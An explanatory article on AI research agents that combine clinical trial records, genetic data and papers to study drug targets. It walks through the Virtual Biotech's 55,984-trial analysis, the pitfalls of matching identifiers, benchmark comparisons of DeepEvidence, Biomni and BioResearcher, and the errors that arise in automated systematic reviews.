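# AI agents that combine clinical and genetic data in medical research: validation, error detection and human oversight

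## Background: medical evidence, genetic data and research agents

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that plans steps, calls tools and databases, runs code, and chooses its next step based on the results. Medical researchers have begun giving these agents questions that used to take a team weeks or months. One common question is which genes make good drug targets. A drug target is the molecule a drug acts on, usually a protein made from a known gene. To answer the question, an agent may search clinical trial records, pull genetic data, read papers, run statistics on what it has collected and write up a pattern, sometimes in under an hour. How far anyone should rely on that pattern depends first on the records, data and papers the agent used.

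### Trials, genes and papers

In a clinical trial, researchers give people a treatment and record what happens to them. The strongest design is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the new treatment and who receives the comparison. If the groups later differ by more than luck could easily produce, the difference comes from the treatment. Drugs normally go through small Phase 1 trials to test safety and dose, then Phase 2 trials to look for signs of benefit, then large Phase 3 trials to compare the drug with a placebo or existing care. Many early trials have no comparison group, which makes them weak evidence that a drug works.

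An agent can find the same trial in three forms. The first is an entry in a trial registry, a public database of trial plans and some results. The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. An entry lists the treatment, who can join, the outcome the investigators committed to measuring, and whether the trial finished. It is good evidence of what the investigators intended but much weaker evidence of why a trial stopped, because sponsors abandon trials for lack of money or volunteers as well as for lack of effect, and many entries include no results.

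The published paper does give results, but nearly always as averages over groups. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research agents for pancreatic cancer, cites a typical case, the randomised trial PA.7. Adding two immunotherapy drugs to standard chemotherapy did not significantly lengthen survival across the patients as a whole. The average does not show whether a minority of them benefited. To find out, researchers need the third form, the individual patient records, which give each participant's age, test results, treatment and outcome. These are controlled-access data, which only approved researchers may use, under conditions, so an agent that works from public sources cannot read them. Even with the records, a subgroup of thirty people may be too small to give a clear answer.

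People's genomes differ at millions of places, called variants. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests up to millions of variants for association with a disease or trait, typically by comparing how common each version of a variant is in people with the disease and people without it. The result is a table with one row per variant. This genetic evidence has an advantage over most observations of patients, because people carry their variants from conception and the disease cannot have produced them.

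A GWAS rarely identifies the responsible gene, though. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a strong signal marks a stretch of DNA that often contains several genes. Most signals also fall outside protein-coding regions. The table does not show whether a drug should raise or lower the relevant protein's activity. A variant also acts for a whole lifetime, whereas a patient might take the drug for a year at the age of sixty.

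Variant databases and gene-activity atlases also help to narrow things down. Some variant databases, of which gnomAD is the best known, record how common each variant is in different populations. Others, such as ClinVar, collect laboratories' judgements on whether a variant causes disease. A variant that is common among healthy adults is unlikely to cause a severe childhood illness, but rarity alone is only weak evidence that a variant causes disease. Gene-activity atlases record which genes are switched on in which tissues and cells, and what they can show depends on the method of measurement. As Li and colleagues explain, bulk measurement averages over all the cells in a sample, single-cell measurement separates the cell types but loses most of their arrangement in the tissue, and spatial measurement restores the arrangement. In their example of what averaging can hide, RNA measurement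 had assigned 77 pancreatic tumours to the "classical" subtype, but a model that analysed other slides from the same tumours found regions of a different subtype, "basal-like", in 30 of them. Spatial data can show that two cell types sit side by side, but only an experiment that disturbs one of them can show whether they influence each other.

The published literature holds most of what the databases leave out, including experiments in cells and animals, reasons for choosing one method over another, objections, and some failures. Many failures are never published, so a search of papers tends to make an idea look better supported than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a registry entry, a journal article and a later review may all describe one study, in which case an agent that retrieves all three has found one piece of evidence. Analyses that look separate may also share patients or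 a public dataset. Li and colleagues therefore want agents to record the dependencies between sources along with each claim's provenance, which is the record linking the claim to the source passage, data version, code and settings that produced it.

### Association, cause, effect size and p-value

Two things are associated when knowing one helps predict the other. One causes the other if changing the first would change the second. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, but taking away their lighters would not prevent it, because smoking explains both. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor affects both of the things measured. Randomised trials deal with it by assigning treatments by chance. Almost all the other data an agent can download, including GWAS tables, consist of associations, so a claim about causes needs further argument.

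Suppose 10 in every 100 people on a placebo have a heart attack within five years, compared with 8 in every 100 on a drug. The effect size is how large that difference is. One paper may report it as two percentage points and another as a 20% reduction in risk. Both are correct, but it is a mistake for a person or program to put the two figures in the same column of a table.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing and only chance separated the groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the example gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 10,000 in each group, the same percentages give a p-value below one in a million, even though the drug is no more effective. A GWAS may include hundreds of thousands of people, so a variant that shifts risk by a few per cent can have a tiny p-value and still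 matter little to any one patient. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is wrong. A small p-value also does not rule out confounding.

In this field, "predict" can refer to a patient's survival or to the benefit of a drug. If patients with a certain marker in their blood live longer whatever treatment they receive, the marker is prognostic. It is predictive, in the sense that matters for choosing a drug, only if the drug's benefit differs between patients with and without it. Li and colleagues warn in particular against presenting a survival signature from patients who never had immunotherapy as a guide to who will respond to immunotherapy. Prognostic and predictive claims both start from a correlation with survival, and only data that compare treatments can distinguish them.

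### How a research agent works

Computer scientists were defining agents in the 1990s, long before agents used language models to make decisions. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes current agents as a loop of goals, plans, actions, observations and revisions. In many of these systems, the language model only produces text. When the next step requires a database, the model writes a structured request, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request, or stops and reports.

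OpenScientist, an open-source agent, repeats this loop ten times unless the user asks for more. In each round, the agent reviews its findings so far, runs new analyses on the user's data, searches the medical literature, reads the relevant abstracts and saves the updated findings to a file (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026, *OpenScientist*). The final report draws on that file.

Tools are important here because language models alone are unreliable at exact work. Ahn reports that, in an evaluation of clinical calculations, access to purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on one family of models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on another. Newer models would probably do better unaided, but the usual approach is still for the model to pick the tool and supply the inputs, and for tested software to do the calculation.

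An agent differs from other software that calls tools in sequence because its intermediate results can change what it does next. For example, an agent looking for a drug target in inflammatory bowel disease queries a GWAS database and finds a strong signal between two genes. It looks up both genes in a single-cell atlas, finds that only one is active in the immune cells of the gut, and searches the trial registry for drugs that act on that gene's protein. If both genes had been active, it could have checked another dataset to choose between them. A fixed pipeline given the same signal would always choose the nearer gene, because its programmer wrote that rule in advance. A chat assistant would describe the signal and wait for the user to decide.

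Li and colleagues make the same distinction between pipelines and agents, and add that it does not depend on the number of steps. A pipeline can be long and elaborate, and an agent limited to a few approved tools can still adapt. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* that ordinary search engines cannot refine their own queries based on the results, so they also count as pipelines.

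This difference is the important one for reviewers, because they can inspect a pipeline before it runs but cannot inspect an agent's steps until it has taken them. The agent may also take different steps if it runs again on the same question. Ahn notes that the freedom that makes agents fast also lets an early error spread through a larger piece of work. In the bowel disease example, if the agent misread the atlas, every later step would investigate the wrong protein, even if each of those steps was done correctly.

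Developers can limit this freedom separately for each action. For instance, an agent might choose its own statistical test but need a person's approval before it changes which patients the analysis includes. Li and colleagues recommend describing autonomy action by action. This advice seems sound, because calling a whole system "autonomous" does very little to show who decided what.

### Leads, findings and results fit for care

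If the agent concludes that the protein in the gut is a promising drug target, readers could interpret that conclusion in at least three ways, and the evidence it needs depends on the interpretation.

It could be a research lead, a suggestion that the protein deserves an experiment. The standard for a lead is fairly low. The sources must exist and contain what the agent reports, the analysis must have used the right data, and an experiment must be able to disprove the idea. A laboratory that follows a bad lead loses time and money, but most laboratories expect to follow some. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* site presents its system of cooperating agents for drug research as a source of leads only, stating that its analyses "generate hypotheses that require further testing and validation". James Zou, who leads the Stanford group behind the system, told Armitage (2026), in *Agentic AI in biomedical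 research*, that agents still make mistakes and that their findings need checking in a real laboratory.

An agent's analysis could produce a publishable finding, for example that blocking a particular protein reduces inflammation. Other researchers will build on such a claim, so they must be able to repeat the analysis, and the effect should hold in data that wasn't used to find it. Someone must also address rival explanations. Evidence that the agent works well does not replace these checks. CellAtria, an agent for single-cell analysis, has processed pancreatic-cancer datasets from retrieval through to results. Li and colleagues count that as evidence that the workflow runs on such data, but not as the discovery of a disease mechanism, because nobody tested one.

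Or it could be a result fit to guide care, meaning that doctors should give patients a drug against the protein. This requires evidence that patients who get the drug end up better off than similar patients who do not, with the harms counted, and that normally means randomised trials and a regulator's approval. Ahn proposes judging evidence about clinical agents by its distance from the action that affects a patient, and research findings can be judged the same way. Retrospective analyses and simulated cases are far from that action, even when their results are good, and peer review does not bring them closer. When *Nature* published work in which an agent system called Robin had proposed treatments, the journal's summary on Nature Asia said that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

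### Systems published in 2026

In 2024, Gao and colleagues described the "AI scientist" as an aspiration. Two years later, leading journals published papers on five agent systems for biomedical research within six months.

*Nature* published papers on two research systems on 19 May. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses that scientists then test in the laboratory. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that combines hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis in one continuous workflow. Biomni followed in *Science* in July. Its Stanford-led developers call it the first general-purpose biomedical agent able to work alongside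 human scientists, according to *Meet Biomni* (Xin, 2026). On 17 September, *Science* published the Virtual Biotech, in which a coordinating agent passes questions to specialist agents, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. OpenScientist, whose code anyone may download and run, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 16 November, according to the listing in Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

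## How agents join trial records, genetic databases and papers

To find out what successful drug targets have in common, a researcher needs a table that pairs each drug's clinical trial outcome with some property of the gene it acts on. These data usually come from separate sources. Trial registries list treatments by name and seldom mention genes, and gene-activity atlases contain nothing about drugs. Someone has to link the two through other databases, and an error at any link can pair an outcome with the wrong gene.

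The Virtual Biotech, the Stanford system of cooperating agents, built such a table from 55,984 trials. Its study includes most of the joins that agents make in drug research, so this section follows it step by step.

### Earlier evidence on genetic support

Only about one in ten drug programmes that enter clinical trials ends in an approved drug, so a way to predict success from a drug's target would save a great deal of money. Genetic support is a well-studied possible predictor. A target has genetic support when variants in or near its gene are associated with the disease the drug is supposed to treat. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. Some of the same researchers had earlier put the figure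 at about two.

"Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success" started from a commercial database of drug development and reduced it to 29,476 target–indication pairs. Each pair consists of the protein a drug targets and the disease it is developed to treat, so drugs that share both count as one pair. The study also collected 81,939 gene–trait pairs from genetic databases. It translated the diseases and traits into Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary librarians use to index medical papers, and scored the similarity between terms from 0 to 1. A drug pair had genetic support if the gene for its target protein was linked to a trait at least 0.8 similar to the indication. That was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.

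The relative success, RS, is a ratio of two proportions:

$RS = \dfrac{X_G / N_G}{X_U / N_U}$

N is the number of pairs that reached a given phase, and X is the number that went on to the next. G marks pairs with genetic support and U marks pairs without. Minikel and colleagues calculated RS for each phase and multiplied the results to get the RS from Phase I to the market. If 10% of unsupported pairs reached the market, an RS of 2.6 would mean that 26% of supported pairs did.

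The estimate was higher when there was more confidence about which gene was responsible. It was 3.7 for genes in OMIM, a catalogue of single-gene diseases, where the responsible gene is usually clear. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no detectable difference. The ratio compares only mechanisms that companies had already taken into trials, and most disease-associated genes are far from that stage. In type 2 diabetes, for instance, 217 genes had GWAS support before 2020, but only one launched drug target had support from GWAS alone.

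Other researchers have found much the same pattern. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that drug targets with genetic support were more than twice as likely to be approved when the causal gene was clear. For single-gene diseases, genetic evidence also predicted later successes. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that the odds of having genetic support were 27% lower for stopped trials than for other trials (odds ratio 0.73).

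### From one question to 37,075 agents

The Virtual Biotech study examined which other features of a target's gene are associated with success in trials. According to the Stanford site, the coordinating agent, called the Chief Scientific Officer, settles the scope with the user and combines the specialist agents' results. The specialists cover fields such as statistical genetics, drug chemistry, disease biology and clinical data, and use different tools and databases. A reviewer agent examines the methods and claims and can prompt further analysis where the evidence is incomplete. Because the reviewer is also an AI agent, its approval is weaker than an outside check.

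The hard part of this study was obtaining the trial outcomes. Databases that link drugs to targets often record the highest phase a drug has reached, which is useful for many analyses. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, a study that applied Minikel's method to public data, used the highest phase of 37,377 target–indication pairs from ChEMBL, a public database of drugs and drug-like molecules. But the highest phase does not show whether a particular trial met its goal or how many volunteers suffered side effects. That information is in registries, papers, company announcements and regulators' documents.

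The system therefore started 37,075 agents, one for each trial. *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the search order. Each agent first checked the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. If the result was missing, it looked for a published paper, and if that was not enough, it searched further. It then had to work out the trial's design, decide whether the trial had met its goal, collect the adverse events (any harm to participants during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it) and enter everything in a fixed format.

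The agents finished in about six hours. The researchers calculated that a single agent would have needed 1,839 hours, or about three minutes per trial, so the equivalent of roughly 300 agents was working at any moment. Business Today reports that the cataloguing and analysis together took "less than a week". Human teams would need years to do the same work.

Giving each trial its own agent also prevents a misunderstanding from carrying over from one trial to the next, as may happen when a single agent works through a thousand trials in sequence. It does not prevent faults that all the agents share. If their common instructions were unclear about, for example, whether a trial that meets one of its two main goals counts as a success, thousands of agents could make the same wrong choice.

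There were about two-thirds as many agents as trials, so about a third of the trials had no dedicated agent. Anyone checking the dataset would want to know where the outcomes for those trials came from. If they came from an existing database, the table mixes two kinds of label, which may have different error rates.

### Scoring the target genes

Other agents used single-cell atlases to calculate features of each target gene. Business Today describes two features that turned out to matter. Cell-type specificity is how concentrated a gene's activity is in a particular type of cell, and bimodality is how far the gene behaves like an on-off switch rather than a dimmer.

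Researchers have several formulas for specificity. A common one, tau, compares a gene's activity in each of n cell types with its activity in the cell type where it is highest:

$\tau = \dfrac{\sum_i (1 - x_i / x_{max})}{n - 1}$

A gene equally active in all the cell types scores 0, and a gene active in only one scores 1. Specificity plausibly matters in drug development because a drug acts wherever its target is, so a drug whose target is confined to one type of immune cell can do harm in fewer places.

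A gene's activity is bimodal when cells fall into two groups, one with high activity and one with low, and an average would hide this split. Two genes may have the same average activity in a tissue even though one is moderately active in every cell and the other is very active in half the cells and silent in the rest. A drug against the second gene's protein would have no target in half the cells.

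Genetic support belongs to a gene and a disease together, so the researcher has to match disease names when joining the data. A specificity score can belong to the gene alone, which removes that source of error, but it also means that a gene active only in liver cells gets the same high score whether the company is developing the drug for hepatitis or for asthma.

### From trial to drug to target to gene

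The specificity score now has to be matched to the right row of the trial table. This means linking the trial to its drug, the drug to the protein it acts on, and the protein to its gene. Ifinatamab deruxtecan, an experimental cancer drug, shows how much can go wrong in these steps. It is an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that finds a chosen protein on cells and delivers a toxic payload to them. Its target protein is B7-H3, which the Virtual Biotech examined in another analysis.

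Agents first have to match drug names, which vary across registries and papers. Ifinatamab deruxtecan, for example, also appears as I-DXd, DS-7300 and DS-7300a. A program that does not link these names may treat them as separate drugs, or may fail to find a target for some of them and drop those trials. The dropped trials are unlikely to be a random sample, because companies use code names early in development and a drug gets its generic name later. A drug abandoned after Phase I may have only a code name. Dropping such drugs would remove failures from the table and overstate the success rate.

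The agent next joins the drug to its target, but this drug has two. The antibody binds B7-H3, and the payload blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I, which nearly all cells use. The row gets a much lower specificity score if the table includes only the enzyme than if it includes only B7-H3. If the table includes both, a single trial result counts twice. Many ordinary drugs raise the same problem because they act on several proteins, and so do trials of two drugs given together.

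Researchers have dealt with drugs that have several listed targets in different ways. Minikel and colleagues left out combination treatments and kept every listed target of the remaining drugs. When they repeated the analysis with only the drugs that had exactly one target, the results were very similar. The *Human Pleiotropic Map* study instead used ChEMBL's hand-curated entries for the target believed to produce each drug's therapeutic effect. This avoids double counting but depends on the curators being right about the mechanism.

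A drug database can list the wrong target gene even for a drug with one obvious mechanism. Minikel and colleagues found that their database usually listed the receptor as the target of replacement hormones, but for a minority of programmes it listed the hormone. They changed the insulin gene, INS, to the insulin receptor gene, INSR, so that all the programmes followed one rule. This correction would be essential in an analysis of cell-type specificity, because INS is active almost only in the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, while INSR is active in many tissues. Without it, the same drug could be rated as highly specific or as barely specific, depending on who entered its target.

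The agent then has to match the target's name to the gene's. Gene databases list B7-H3 as CD276. *BIORESEARCHER* (Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of topoisomerase I, which is also written "Topo-I", "topo1" and "TOP1". Its identifier is CHEMBL1781 in ChEMBL and ENSG00000198900 in Ensembl, a genome database. Converting between identifiers is routine if the starting name is unambiguous, but many names are ambiguous. PSMA, a target of prostate cancer drugs, has the gene symbol FOLH1. The symbols PSMA1 to PSMA7 belong to unrelated genes for parts of the machinery that breaks down proteins in practically every cell. A program that matched "PSMA" to the most similar symbol would give a fairly specific drug target the score of one found in practically every cell, and the output would look normal.

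An analysis needs disease codes when it requires genetic support or compares disease areas. Kinas and colleagues list several competing coding systems, including EFO, DOID and MONDO, which divide diseases differently. One source may have an entry for small-cell lung cancer where another has only lung cancer. Treating the two as identical brings in genetic evidence about other lung tumours, but requiring an exact match excludes evidence that may be relevant. Minikel and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.8 and found that their estimate was sensitive to this choice.

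They also lost a lot of data when matching it to MeSH terms. They found a term for 93% of the gene–disease links from OMIM, but for only 25,124 of 49,599 traits (51%) in their main GWAS source. Some of that loss was deliberate, since many GWAS traits are body measurements with no clear bearing on a disease. Other decisions needed human judgement. When they looked closely at type 2 diabetes, they removed seven approved targets of doubtful relevance to the disease, including HMGCR, the target of cholesterol-lowering statins.

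Small error rates add up across successive joins. If each of four joins is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, about 11% of the rows contain at least one mistake. Most of these rows look normal, because a wrong gene also has a specificity score.

### What the trial study found

Stanford researchers report that drugs targeting cell-type-specific genes were 40% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II and 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower rates of adverse events. The preprint's abstract links these figures to cell-type specificity alone. Business Today links them to targets that were both cell-type-specific and switch-like, but the abstract is the more reliable source.

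All three figures are relative, so their importance depends on the base rate. Suppose 10% of the comparison drugs reach the market. A 48% increase takes that to 14.8%, so a company that chose only specific targets would get about five more drugs to market for every 100 entering trials. More than 85 would still fail, so a drug aimed at any single target would probably not work. If 25 in 100 patients on the comparison drugs had an adverse event, a 32% reduction would lower that to 17. These gains would be valuable to an industry that spends so much on failures.

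"More likely" can also mean either a higher probability or higher odds. The calculation above treats 48% as an increase in probability. If it is an increase in the odds, 10% becomes 14.1% instead of 14.8%, which is a small difference. The difference is larger for the step from Phase I to Phase II because more drugs pass. If half the comparison drugs pass, a 40% increase in probability means that 70% of the specific ones do, while the same increase in the odds means about 58%.

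If the figures are ratios of probabilities and both start from Phase I, dividing 1.48 by 1.40 gives about 1.06. Drugs against specific targets that had reached Phase II would then do only about 6% better than others from that point on, so nearly all their advantage would come from the first step. Minikel and colleagues found the opposite pattern for genetic support, which was least useful in Phase I, where trials mainly test safety, and most useful in Phases II and III. An advantage in Phase I would fit with the lower rate of adverse events. Choosing specific targets may therefore improve drugs' safety more than their effectiveness.

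The abstract omits how the agents' outcome labels were checked, whether each row in the analysis was a trial or a target, what the analysis adjusted for, and whether any data were held out. Readers would need to look these up in the *Science* paper to weigh the results. All three results depend on the labels. The usual check is for people to label a random sample of trials without seeing the agents' answers and then compare the two sets of labels.

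The result could change considerably depending on whether each row is a trial or a target. A drug that sells well goes on to have many more trials, so if each trial is a row, its target can appear hundreds of times, always with the same specificity score and a drug that succeeded. The abstract also equates reaching the market with Phase IV, the stage for studies of drugs already on sale, and popular drugs have the most Phase IV trials. Counting each target–indication pair once, as Minikel and colleagues did, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. In their data, 42 of the 450 targets with a launched drug accounted for 39% of all launched pairs.

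The choice also affects how precise the results are. The sample contains 55,984 trials, but all the trials of drugs against one protein share a single gene score. In a comparison of specific and unspecific genes, the number of independent observations is therefore closer to the number of different targets, which is far smaller than the number of trials. An analysis that treats every trial as independent will produce p-values that are much too small.

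King and colleagues' statistical models accounted for other properties of the target and the disease. Without a similar adjustment, differences between disease areas could produce the association, since some areas have both more specific targets and easier trials. Business Today reports that the pattern appeared in cancer and in brain, heart, kidney and lung diseases, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude other kinds of confounding.

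King and colleagues also tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and researchers could test cell-type specificity in the same way. They would fix the scoring rule using trials that ended before a certain date, then check how well it predicted the outcomes of later trials. This check would matter more than usual here because the agents searched many features for ones associated with success, and some will appear to be associated by chance.

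The Virtual Biotech can also analyze a single trial. Its agents examined a trial that ended early after vixarelimab, an antibody against the receptor OSMRβ, had limited success in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They combined the trial record with molecular data and suggested that the drug may have failed because other signals can do the same job as the one it blocks. They also proposed using a biological marker that covers the wider group of signals to choose future patients. Several explanations could fit a single trial's outcome, so the agents' explanation is a hypothesis to test by experiment.

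### Biomni and DeepEvidence

The Virtual Biotech divides the work among specialists in advance. Biomni, Stanford's general-purpose agent, leaves more to the model, which chooses from a large collection of biomedical tools and databases for each question. Moran explains in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* that its developers began by observing that tools, papers and health records are multiplying while discovery gets slower and more expensive. With a general agent, a user can ask about a rare variant and then about a drug's side effects without anyone building a new workflow.

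The drawback is that the model can choose badly. When an analysis needs a drug's target, several databases can supply it, but their answers may differ. One may list every protein the drug has been seen to bind, and another only the protein responsible for its effect. If Biomni picks different databases on different runs, it can link the same trial to different genes.

In *DeepEvidence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an agent designed to avoid this kind of problem. It searches knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as "this gene is associated with this disease". A coordinating agent directs two kinds of research agent. One searches broadly, collecting everything directly linked to a starting point, such as all the drugs linked to a disease across several graphs. The other takes the most promising items and follows chains of links from them, or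 traces references from paper to paper. As they search, the coordinator adds the important items, links and supporting evidence to a separate evidence graph.

DeepEvidence handles part of the matching in its search tools. A single query about a drug triggers parallel searches of ChEMBL, Open Targets (a public platform that links genes, diseases and drugs) and other sources, so the model does not need details of how each one works. To move between graphs, the agents look for items that appear in both, which Wang and colleagues call bridge entities. This is the same join described earlier. If an agent wrongly treats two similar names as the same gene, every link it follows afterwards describes the wrong biology. A reviewer can at least look for the mistake in the evidence graph.

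Wang and colleagues compared DeepEvidence with Biomni and with ordinary language models that could search the literature. The two agents ran on the same model, GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | DeepEvidence | Biomni | Sonnet 4.5 with literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), medicine | 40.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
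| LitQA2 (answers found in research papers) | 80.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| SuperGPQA, hard medical questions | 47.1 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| TrialPanorama (evidence from clinical trials) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |

Biomni did worse than a plain model with a search tool on three of the four tests. Wang and colleagues think this happened because Biomni often made only a few queries before answering and because its large toolset led it to pick irrelevant tools. Their explanation is plausible, but they were testing a competitor's system against their own. Some of the tests also seem to have been small. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case 40% and 20% would mean 12 and 6 correct answers.

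DeepEvidence scored 68% at choosing a promising target for a given disease, compared with 56% for Biomni. The gap was wider at estimating how many participants a trial needs, where DeepEvidence scored 68% and Biomni 20%.

One of the tests measured how much evidence the agents missed. Wang and colleagues gave the agents the question and entry criteria of published reviews and asked for newer trials to add. DeepEvidence found at least one for 90% of the reviews, compared with 50% for Biomni. But its thirty best candidates contained only 44% of the trials it should have found, and Biomni's contained 30%. An agent can return a relevant, well-sourced set of trials that leaves out more than half of the evidence. This matters for a study of which drugs succeed, because the missing trials may have had different results.

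### BioResearcher's playbooks and the identifier tests

BioResearcher, from the Polish company Ingenix.AI, gives the model less freedom. Its developers wrote research playbooks for common drug development questions and keep numbered versions of them. The coordinating agent matches a user's question to a playbook, breaks the question into parts and passes these to specialist agents that work separately. Each result includes references to its sources, such as a trial's registry number. Before writing the report, the system extracts individual claims from drafts by different language models, groups those that address the same point, and puts them through several rounds of argument.

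A playbook makes the method easier to inspect. If it specifies which database supplies drug targets, a reviewer can object to that choice once, and the correction applies to every later run. With version numbers, readers can also tell whether two reports disagree because the evidence changed or because the method did. However, a mistake in a playbook recurs every time it is used, and an unusual question may not fit any playbook well. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears if they all received the same wrongly matched record.

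BioResearcher looked for tumours that might respond to drugs against ATR, a protein that helps cells survive DNA damage. Tumours missing certain other genes might depend on ATR to stay alive. BioResearcher's ranking made distinctions that a system would have missed if it had only joined the tables and sorted by p-value. It treated loss of the gene TP53 as a sign that the ATR pathway was active, and ranked loss of another gene, ATM, as the candidate with the best support from mechanism and clinical evidence. It marked loss of APC as exploratory and relevant only to colorectal cancer.

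Kinas and colleagues also tested whether systems could give known answers without giving plausible wrong ones. They wrote 30 questions about biomarkers, measurable signs that help to select patients for a drug, and gave each a correct answer and an incorrect one from related biology. BioResearcher included the correct answer in its top ten 74.7% of the time and OpenAI's Deep Research did so 68.9% of the time, but with only 30 questions that difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger for leaving out the incorrect answer, which BioResearcher did 96.8% of the time and Deep Research did 81.1% of the time.

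BioResearcher's playbooks gave it no advantage in general data analysis. It scored 89.3% on BixBench, a set of biological data problems, while the coding agent Claude Code scored 90% with the same software packages available. BioResearcher's benefits are mostly in how it finds, matches and documents evidence.

BioResearcher's developers measured the matching separately, which few others have done. Their set of 109 simple tests includes a group on identifiers and medical vocabularies, with tasks such as finding the correct database entry for a named item. GPT-5.5 on its own reached the top grade on 65.7% of these, and on 67.7% when it did more reasoning. More reasoning evidently helps little when a model needs to look something up. CellType, a specialist agent, reached 81.8%. The better version of BioResearcher reached 84.9%, so it still fell short of the top grade on about one question in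 seven. The developers designed the tests and used a language model to grade the answers, so the ranking may favour their system.

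## Errors in reading papers and trial records

Even when names and identifiers are matched correctly, the numbers recorded for them can be wrong. Suppose a trial gave a blood pressure drug to 100 patients and found an average fall of 8 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). To use that result in a conclusion about the drug, someone has to find the trial, decide that it fits the question, copy the right figure and combine it with figures from other trials. Researchers call this procedure a systematic review and the combining step a meta-analysis.

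People are slow at extracting data from papers and trial records, and they make many mistakes. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a large audit that could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials, and a review that found extraction error rates of up to 50%. To be useful, an agent needs to make errors that are rarer than people's or easier to find.

### Search and screening

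Search errors are hard to notice because the finished table doesn't show which studies are missing. DeepEvidence, for instance, left more than half of the relevant trials out of its top thirty candidates. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in commercial tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with references. In a test on radiology papers, most of what these tools retrieved was relevant, but they found only a moderate share of the relevant papers.

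The MetaSyn benchmark tests how well agents choose the right studies for a review. It contains 442 reviews from Nature's family of journals, each with its inclusion criteria and the studies that belonged in it. It also includes look-alikes, which seem suitable but break one of the criteria, such as a trial in children when the review is about adults. The agents had to choose from about 140,000 articles. According to *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, retrieval could supply up to 90.9% of the right studies, but the agents' choices were "alarmingly unreliable".

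Reviewers choose which studies to include by screening titles and abstracts, then the full text of those that remain. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*, put the risk that a single screener wrongly excludes a relevant study at about 13%. They wrote the statement for Cochrane, which publishes the best-known collection of systematic reviews in medicine, and for three partner bodies. They suggest that AI could act as a second screener in rapid reviews, which often have only one.

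*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) reports that a workflow called otto-SR screens records better than two people. In a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity) and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Graduate-level researchers kept 81.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 98.1% of the irrelevant ones. If a search returned 10,000 records and 100 of them were relevant, otto-SR would miss about 3 relevant studies and the researchers about 18. Each would also keep around 200 irrelevant records, so about two-thirds of the records kept would be irrelevant.

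Two people working together did surprisingly poorly, missing 18% of the relevant studies, whereas Flemyng and colleagues estimate that one person misses 13%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same task, but experienced reviewers would probably have been harder to beat.

### Unreported trials, duplicate reports and retractions

Unpublished failures can bias an average even if an agent finds every published trial. Suppose sponsors run ten equally large trials of a drug that does nothing. By chance, five show a benefit of 4 percentage points and five show a harm of 4 points. If the sponsors publish all five good results and only one bad one, the published trials show an average benefit of 2.7 points. An agent could extract all six results correctly and still wrongly conclude that the drug works.

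Trial registries help identify unreported trials because sponsors are supposed to register a trial before they know its result. An agent can list the registered trials, mark those with no paper and no posted results, and add up how many patients they enrolled. It should record their outcomes as "not reported", rather than as zero effects or failures. A person can then ask the investigators for the results. Sinopoulou, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Primary author contact for systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, found that most review teams never ask, even though almost half of contacted authors reply.

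An agent can also distort the average by counting several reports of one trial as separate trials. This mistake is easy to make because the reports often differ in lead author and number of participants. If two equally precise trials find effects of 10 and 0, their average is 5. If the agent enters two reports of the first trial as separate trials, the average rises to 6.7 and looks more precise, although no more patients were treated. Many papers give the trial's registry number, so an agent can catch most duplicates by matching those numbers before it pools the results.

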